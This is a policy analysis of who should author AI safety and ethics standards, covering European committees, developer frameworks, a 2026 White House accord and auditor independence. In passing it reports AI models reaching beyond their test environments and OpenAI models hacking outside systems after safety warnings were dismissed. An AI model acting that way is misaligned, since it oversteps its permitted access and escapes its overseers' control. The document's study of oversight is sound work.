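# Independent Expert Bodies as Authors of AI Safety and Ethics Standards, and Their Access to Data

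## What an AI standard is and who writes it today

An AI standard is a written specification that an AI system, a test of such a system, or an organisation that builds one must meet. Standards can be voluntary or binding, and they cover matters such as shared vocabulary, the records a company must keep, and the requests a chatbot must refuse. The companies that build the most capable systems write most of the specifications they follow, and they also hold most of the information needed to judge the quality of those specifications. A rival proposal would have the specifications written by independent expert bodies, which choose their members for competence and whose findings the regulated companies cannot control.

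The companies in question are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The boundary of this group depends on the definition. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials can check the number of operations, but it tracks capability only loosely because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

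### Standards, laws, evaluations and audits

Standards organisations use the word "standard" in a narrower sense. Electropedia's *standard* (2013) gives the definition written by ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind a large share of the world's technical standards. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", for common and repeated use, and adds in a note that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The older definition in ISO (1976) required broader participation. It called for the consensus or general approval of "all interests affected", which, read literally, includes people who never bought the product.

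AI companies and governments use the word "standard" more loosely. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to have "minimum internal standards" for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. These are standards in the broad sense of any written specification, but not under the ISO and IEC definition, because no outside committee has to agree to them and no recognised body has to approve them.

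An AI standard turns an ethical principle into something testers can check. For example, the rule that a model must refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent rests on an ethical principle, roughly that technology should not help people commit murder. Nearly everyone accepts that principle, but no engineer could test a product against it. A standard has to list which requests count, such as those for a synthesis route but not those about the history of chemical warfare. It also has to describe how a tester should phrase and disguise the requests, and set how many refusals are enough, say 999 in every 1,000.

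Legislators can give the refusal rule the force of law by writing it into a statute themselves or by requiring companies to follow a standard that somebody else wrote. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, HZN, uses "normative document" as the generic term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. A regulation differs from the others in who adopts it and what happens to a company that ignores it.

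An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might send a model a few thousand disguised requests for nerve agent recipes and count the refusals. Without a standard, nobody can tell whether the resulting number is good enough. An audit is a structured check, by someone outside the company, of whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets a standard. An auditor might check whether the model the company tested is the one it sells, whether engineers had trained it on the test questions, and whether the final report includes every failure, all without sending the model any requests.

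Under the White House deadlines, the six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their internal standards are due. Until then, the auditors will have little to check except the companies' existing claims. Afterwards, they will check each company against its own standard. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

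### Four jobs

People debating who should "set the standards" tend to conflate four jobs that different people could do: deciding what risk is acceptable, specifying how to measure it, measuring it, and enforcing the result.

In the example, deciding what risk is acceptable means choosing the figure of 999 in 1,000. Even at that rate, a determined person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one useful answer. Whether society should accept that risk depends on how much the answer would help a poisoner, how many people might die, and how many chemistry students a stricter model would turn away. Toxicologists can inform the choice, but they can't measure which figure is right.

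Specifying the measurement is more technical. A model that fails to refuse an average of one harmful request in 1,000 still has about a 37% chance of refusing every request in a 1,000-request test, so a perfect score doesn't establish that the failure rate is lower than that. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 3,000 requests with no failures. The choice of requests probably matters more than the number, since almost any model will do well on undisguised requests.

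Measuring takes skilled people, computing power and access to the model. Enforcement means somebody decides what happens after a failure, which could be a delayed release, a fine, or nothing.

Real proposals divide these jobs differently. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress in December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government would do all four jobs. It would set the safety standards, place its own evaluators inside the companies, and stop a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release but leave the testing to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies officially approved to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Hashim and colleagues think such a licence would in effect formalise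 what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act relies on the same kind of private tester and contains no binding federal safety standards.

California divides the work differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. An outsider can therefore measure with full independence but still use a threshold that the company chose.

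### Who the authors are

Formal standards organisations are the oldest kind of author. In information technology, ISO and IEC work through a joint committee, JTC 1. Under the procedure in ISO/IEC (1994), a draft becomes an international standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. The current ISO/IEC directives also call for consensus, which "requires the resolution of substantial objections". Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI work through policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. It does not list requests that a model must refuse. National bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and those experts' employers, often companies, usually pay for their time. Membership fees and document sales fund ISO, and ISO/IEC (2004), the guide that contains the official definition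 of "standard", sells for €234.74.

The European organisations CEN and CENELEC work in a similar way, through national delegations, and are funded by members' fees and some money from the European Commission. Their joint committee on AI drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission has formally accepted such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, which is why industry's influence on these committees has become controversial.

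Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company promises to have in place. Employees write the policy, and the company funds it and can revise it. The practice developed alongside voluntary promises to government. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that seven companies committed in 2023 to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish a framework, though it leaves most of the content to them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, according to Ziosi.

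AI companies pool this work through industry associations. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its member companies fund it. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more ambitious standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves, but FINRA answers to a federal agency. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies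 had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

The planned authority would write standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, certify auditors, and set the criteria for which models need evaluation. That last power is considerable because "frontier model" has no settled meaning, and some people in the industry fear it would create a barrier to competitors, especially makers of open models. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller account of the plan in Chinese, reports this worry and adds that the organisers did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta and many open-model developers.

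Government institutes are newer than the formal organisations and have more technical staff than most regulators. The UK founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In July 2026 it moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI is publicly funded, and the taskforce it grew from had an initial £100 million. It does research and tests advanced models, some before release, under agreements with the developers.

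Its American counterpart also dates from November 2023 and is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation in the guise of national security and promised in a department statement that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026, but CAISI remains in common use.

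The centre issues no binding standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as developing guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards, and evaluating models under voluntary agreements. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, a task that fits poorly with neutral measurement. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring, guest researcher posts and work with non-profits as its routes for bringing in people. Its operating funding was $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years, if the figure in Granted AI's commercial blog post *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* is right. The centre is also close to politics. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports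 that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre and that three of its senior staff were to move to the White House.

Expert panels mostly assess evidence and leave others to write the rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. About a hundred researchers contribute to it, and some thirty governments nominated advisers. The UK government funds the report's secretariat.

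### Safety, ethics and the data

Safety standards aim to prevent injury, loss of control and other serious damage. Ethics standards concern how a system ought to treat people, including fairness between groups, privacy and honesty about being a machine. A rule about what a model must refuse can belong to either kind. A ban on giving out nerve agent recipes is a safety rule, and people argue mainly about where to draw the line and how to test it. When the rule covers jokes about religion or advice on assisted dying, people disagree about whether the model should refuse at all. Ethics standards often deal with such disagreement by specifying a procedure instead of an answer. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out how a design team should identify the values of the people a product will affect, but leaves the ethical decisions to the team.

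Government institutes have largely kept to safety. CAISI's brief is "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and when Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, observers took the change as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. Safety is harder to separate from ethics than these mandates suggest, because deciding how much risk of a poisoning to accept in order to help chemists is also an ethical judgement.

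Writing any kind of standard requires facts held mostly by the companies. Frontier developers choose the training data, run the first tests, keep the logs of what users ask, and have working models months before the public does. They also employ many of the people who understand the results; Ziosi cites their hold on technical expertise as one reason California lets them design their own practices. An outsider with an ordinary account can send the nerve agent requests and count refusals, but she cannot see how many real users got an answer or whether the test questions were in the training data. She also cannot find out what the model would explain with its safeguards switched off, which a standard-writer must know to judge how much depends on those safeguards.

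Companies can give outside evaluators access to their models when they choose, as they did under voluntary agreements with CAISI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

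Should the companies that know AI systems best write the standards for them, or should independent experts with nothing to sell? And what must the writers be able to see, whoever they are, before their standards deserve trust?

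## Whether industry should write the standards

The argument for giving the job to independent experts has five premises:

1. A standard fixes how much risk society accepts and who pays for it.
2. Developers gain from lenient standards, or from strict ones that burden their rivals.
3. That interest shapes what gets written when developers do the writing.
4. Independent experts would write better standards.
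5. They can do so only with data that developers hold.

If all five premises are true, independent experts should write the standards, and developers should have to show them the relevant data. Premises 1 to 3 are only criticisms of industry. Someone could accept all three and still want developers to write the standards because they think anyone else would do it worse. That comparison comes in premise 4. Judging premises 4 and 5 requires a closer look at independence, expertise and data. Premises 1 to 3 need less preparation, and there is evidence on them from European standards committees and medical research.

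### What a standard decides

Premise 1 is plainly true of thresholds. In the nerve agent example, whoever sets the threshold at 999 refusals in 1,000 accepts a risk on behalf of people who might be poisoned. Frontier developers already make such choices. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), they promised to keep risks below "pre-defined thresholds" that they set themselves.

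The EU's AI Act leaves similar choices to standards committees. Article 9 requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system (one used in education, employment or the courts, for example) to be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't say how much is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out in *Bias baked in* (2025) that somebody then has to decide how much bias a system can have and how representative its training data must be. Its investigation is the most detailed public account of how Europe's AI standards get written.

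Definitions in standards can also favour companies, and one of the sharper European disputes was about the definition of risk. ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are those of the organisation that uses the standard. A firm selling software that screens job applications could then weigh the unfair rejection of applicants against higher sales, leaving the applicants to bear the harm. An expert who sat on both the international and the European AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The European Commission agreed that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

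Many standards don't involve such a decision. A common file format for test results, for example, saves everyone trouble without setting an acceptable failure rate. Premise 1 is true of standards that set thresholds and of the definitions those thresholds depend on, which probably cover most of what people argue about in AI safety.

### What developers gain

Lenient standards save developers money. The same expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and that lobbying had kept many ISO and IEC texts at the level of recommendations. If a safety test delays a release by two months, the developer loses two months of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Most of the test's benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have been harmed, and they don't pay the developer for it.

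A developer can also profit from a strict standard if its rivals find it harder to meet. Suppose compliance costs €2 million a year regardless of a company's size. A company with revenue of €10 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, and a start-up with revenue of €10 million would spend 20%. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, expect technical standards to act as barriers to market entry, particularly for start-ups, and report significant annual costs for companies that follow the European ones. Robert Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Linda Jäck works for the policy institute of a venture capital firm. Both therefore have interests of their own, though these don't affect the fixed-cost calculation.

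The easiest standard for a company to meet is one that describes what it already does. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies submit their internal policies, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame." The resulting standard could be demanding and still require no change from the companies that wrote it, so strictness alone is weak evidence that they acted in the public interest. It would be more useful to know what the standard requires them to change.

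Membership rules can further limit who writes the standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is open only to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. This excludes start-ups that build on other companies' models and people who only use the models.

However, not all developers want weak rules. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for AI regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about the US government's role. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal standards. Anthropic's chief executive went further in November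 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and proposes principles for legislation.

Such proposals could come from honest alarm or from a wish for rules that only rich companies can afford, and the public documents are consistent with either motive. Premise 2 does not depend on the motive, because it concerns what developers stand to gain, not whether they try to gain it.

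### Seats on the European committee

The best evidence on who writes AI standards concerns JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. The two organisations don't publish its membership, and under their code of conduct participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, added people others had named in posts, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

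The list is incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300, so the sample may cover from under half to about 70% of the committee. Self-reporting could well skew the proportions, because consultants, unlike civil servants, look for clients on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume such a skew.

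In March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness group, led by the European trade union confederation ETUC, surveyed the committee's members. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The reply gives neither exact shares nor a response rate, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics. In January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

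Much of the disagreement might be due to how each count classifies consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, industry's share of the same sample would have been 38% instead of 55%. JTC 21 members who work for consultancies don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so neither count can settle the disagreement.

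Frontier developers hold few of the seats that Corporate Europe Observatory identified. It found four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, together about 8% of the sample. More than half of the corporate members represented European companies, such as Philips. JTC 21 is also writing standards for high-risk systems. The EU put its rules for general-purpose models in a separate code of practice, whose chairs included academics such as Yoshua Bengio. The count is therefore evidence about industry's weight in AI standards generally, but it is little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

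National committees decide how their delegations vote on JTC 21's drafts, whereas the four organisations the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote. A few of these committees publish their membership, so the numbers for them are firmer. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the seats on the French committee and civil society 4%. Industry also holds over half the seats on the British committee, where two of the 89 members come from civil society, and 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch one.

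A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager." The expert spoke anonymously, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

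Seats are also an imperfect measure of influence. According to an officer on one national committee, about twenty people keep track of the work and five at most write the text. A few company engineers or trade unionists could therefore shape a standard even on a committee where other groups hold most of the seats. Leadership positions are also split between large companies and representatives of smaller ones. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though they must present the position their national committee has agreed. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the JTC 21 working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

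### From the seats to the text

Supporting Premise 3 requires evidence that industry's interests shaped the wording of a standard, as well as evidence that companies held seats on the committee. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest anyone has come to showing this. According to the expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited it at the international level and was also editing the European counterpart. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, thought the fit was poor because 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act concerns products. The argument delayed the work by more than a year and ended in an agreement to go through the text line by line. The European Commission has since ruled 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality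 management requirement, partly because of the standard's concept of risk.

The companies in this episode tried to carry over a text that suited them, and they failed. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspect that the delay was the aim, since large companies prefer to keep the work at ISO, but they offer no proof. ISO adopted the disputed definition of risk in 2009 for risk management in general, so AI companies didn't invent it.

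Subtler influence would be harder to detect. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had one from a company. An editor who writes the first draft settles many questions that nobody later thinks to reopen. But showing that a company's interest decided any of them would require the early drafts and minutes, and CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential.

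Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, both have experience of European standard-setting. They object to its use for fundamental rights because it lacks adequate public scrutiny, accountability and opportunities to participate, though they accept its use for making products work together or providing minimum levels of health and safety. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their argument that these weaknesses allow well-resourced companies to shape standards to suit themselves and weaken the protection of others. Their criticism is about what the rules permit and doesn't measure how far companies have taken advantage of them.

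Yeung and Shaw propose a "twin track". On the first, CEN, CENELEC and their sister organisation ETSI would keep writing standards for interoperability and for minimum health and safety protection. The second would cover standards that affect many groups of people, especially where their interests conflict directly with the provider's or the matter is politically contentious. For these, the European Commission would oversee a more open process for drafting "common specifications", which the AI Act already allows as a substitute for standards.

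It isn't obvious which track frontier safety standards belong on. A standard for refusing nerve agent requests fits the first because it provides a minimum level of health and safety protection, but it also fits the second because it sets the interests of potential victims against those of the company. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria for choosing a track need more work. Their proposal also changes who presides over the process without guaranteeing that independent experts will write the standards, since officials could still rely on company engineers for the first draft.

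JTC 21 was going to miss its August 2025 deadline, and Yeung saw this as an opportunity for the Commission to step in. The Commission has so far declined, telling the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It relies instead on checks during and after drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and the Commission reviews each standard before it takes effect. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes another check, a public enquiry in which any stakeholder from a member country can comment on a draft. These checks give outsiders a chance to catch a bad clause, but they are less helpful when a draft omits something it should cover.

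### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied the effect of commercial interests with far better data. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies the manufacturer had sponsored with studies it had not. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At that rate, if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The review found no clear difference for harmful side effects, but it had much less evidence on them.

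Sponsored studies didn't look worse on the usual checks of method, and they reported adequate blinding more often than other studies. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks were missing some kind of industry bias. A sponsor can influence a result before the trial begins, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, and then run the trial impeccably. An AI developer could similarly influence a test's result by choosing which harmful requests to include.

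Unlike the European evidence, the review has a comparison group. It can't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because manufacturers may fund the drugs most likely to work. It also concerns research findings rather than standards. A sponsor can design a trial more or less as it likes, while members of a standards committee have to persuade competitors and national delegations. The analogy with drug trials therefore fits a developer's own safety framework better than JTC 21, because under such a framework a single company chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and reports the results.

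The evidence thus supports Premise 3 fairly well where one company writes alone. There is good evidence that companies have the opportunity to shape texts written by many parties to suit their interests, and some evidence that they have tried, but how much of the final text reflects those interests is unknown.

### The White House accord

In the United States, six companies have agreed to write standards for themselves, with President Trump's approval. On 29 September 2026, Trump and an executive from each company signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker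 Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four layers of controls and audits. It included no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The table matches the four layers with the dates that Stan reports from a White House statement.

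| What the accord calls for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
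| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company intends its filters to stop 90% of nerve agent requests and they do, the auditor can report that the filters are working as intended. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the same companies will write the standards and follow them.

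None of this has legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and the words "morally binding" are Trump's. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The pledges that companies made to the previous administration, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), were more definite about what should follow. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress is at an impasse over such rules.

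Reactions differed even among the people involved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions of frontier AI governance open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

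The minimum internal standards due in January will offer a modest test of premise 3. If self-interest shapes them, each company's standards should closely resemble what it was already doing in September. If a company's standards forced it to delay a model or rebuild a safeguard, that would be evidence against the premise. Outsiders can run this test only if the companies publish the standards and enough detail about their earlier practice.

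### Industry's case

Industry's defenders can point to its speed, its willingness to follow rules it has written, its commercial interest in trust and its superior knowledge.

Industry has the better record on speed. If the six companies meet their January deadline, they will have gone from a one-page accord to minimum standards in about four months. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, and more than four years later the Commission told the Ombudsman that none of its standards for the AI Act had yet received official recognition. A test for disguised requests can become useless within months as users find new disguises, so a standard that arrives four years late may protect nobody. Kilian and colleagues estimate that once a standard exists, companies need another 12 months or more to put it into practice.

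But JTC 21 is slow because dozens of parties with opposed interests, including companies, have to agree. Its delays are weak evidence of how fast a small expert body would be if it could decide by majority vote. The accord was quick partly because it postponed the hard part, which is agreeing on how much risk is too much. Industry can be slow too. In 2023, companies promised external testing of their models, but the deadline for hiring external auditors is the end of 2026.

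One argument for letting industry write the standards is that a standard does no good unless companies follow it, and they are more likely to follow one they helped write. Suppose all companies are equal in size and risk, and a strict standard would prevent 80% of serious incidents at any company that followed it, while a mild one would prevent 30%. If every company follows the mild standard but only a third would follow the strict one, the mild standard prevents more incidents overall (30% against about 27%). If half would follow the strict standard, it prevents 40%, which is more than the mild one. Anyone who prefers a strict standard written by outsiders therefore needs to explain why companies would follow it.

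The usual answer is that the law can reward or compel compliance no matter who writes the standards. Most companies would find it impractical to give up the legal presumption attached to the European standards, which would be just as valuable if independent experts had written them. Average compliance is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, because one company that ignores the rules might be enough to cause one. The accord gives companies that didn't sign it no reason to change their behavior, and a signatory that breaks its commitments faces only embarrassment.

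Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the others, made the commercial argument at the White House. "Safety is how trust is earned", he said, as quoted by Basu. Banks and hospitals won't buy a model they are afraid of, and a company whose product helped to kill someone would face lawsuits and might never recover its reputation. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies share these risks to some extent, because the public may not distinguish between developers when one causes a disaster. Each therefore has a reason to want its competitors held to a decent standard, which is a real argument for collective bodies such as the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

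Trust, however, depends on what customers can see. A buyer can tell whether a model writes good code but not whether it would help a poisoner who phrased the request cleverly. This gives companies a reason to invest in looking safe, which is often cheaper than being safe. The victims of a serious failure may not be customers at all, so their distrust costs the company little until they sue. An auditor that a company chooses and pays can make the problem worse, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis when they gave top ratings to bonds whose issuers paid them. The heads of three leading developers have asked for regulation, which they would have had little reason to do if the market rewarded safety well enough.

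Industry's strongest argument for writing the standards is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Trump told reporters after the signing that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because "they're very complex." The European Commission made the point more carefully, telling the Ombudsman that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that industry's role is therefore "central". Someone who has never trained a model could easily write a test that every model passes, or one that is too expensive to run. Developers know which safeguards failed last month, and some of what they know isn't written down.

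Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball, summarising the report, writes that executives had called for faster testing and that the appropriate security checks never took place. OpenAI's staff knew about the danger, but people with other priorities made the decision. Engineers' knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear.

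Outsiders can sometimes find faults in a technical text when they are allowed to read it. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and researchers reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Finding faults is easier than writing a good standard, however, and the reviewers did not need to test a model. How far this applies to frontier AI depends on what kind of advantage developers have over outsiders. The law could require companies to share logs, test results and access to unreleased models, but if their advantage is mostly skills that people acquire only by building frontier models, an independent body would have to recruit from the companies it is supposed to be independent of.

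## What makes a body independent

A standards body could hire half its staff from OpenAI and still be independent of OpenAI in other respects, provided the company had no say over its budget, its director or its reports. Independence has at least six parts, and a body can have some of them without the others:

- who pays for the work
- who appoints the people in charge and can dismiss them
- who chooses the assessor for a particular company or model
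- who controls publication of the findings
- where the staff come from and where they go next
- whether politicians can direct the work

A body is independent of a company to the extent that the company can't reward it for welcome findings, punish it for unwelcome ones, or keep its findings from people who need them. Independence comes in degrees, and a body can be independent of one party but not another. A government laboratory, for example, may be independent of Google but not of a minister. An auditor who depends on a client may still be honest, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

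The external auditors that the White House accord calls for fit this definition poorly. Each company will choose its own auditor, pay it, and presumably be free to replace it the next year. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). That requirement covers only one of the definition's six parts, and it is hard to see how an auditor paid by the developer could meet it.

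### Assessors the client can replace

The best-known failure of this arrangement involved the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities built from mortgages. The agencies were separate companies with government recognition and professional reputations to protect. But a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues note. According to an April 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products, and Senate investigators concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis. Some staff noticed this at the time. In an August 2006 email quoted by Insurance Journal (2011), an employee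 of Standard & Poor's (S&P) wrote that the agencies had "a kind of Stockholm syndrome".

We can't tell from the crisis how much of this was due to who paid, because so much else was going wrong. An older episode provides better evidence. Until 1974, S&P charged investors for its bond ratings while its rival Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying, and the gap disappeared once S&P began charging issuers too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater.

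Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to those paid by investors. Perhaps issuers shared more financial information with the agencies they paid. So payment by the assessed company doesn't always corrupt the assessment. It seems most dangerous when the fees are large, the client can easily go elsewhere, and years may pass before anyone can prove a rating wrong. All three conditions held for mortgage securities and could easily hold for AI audits.

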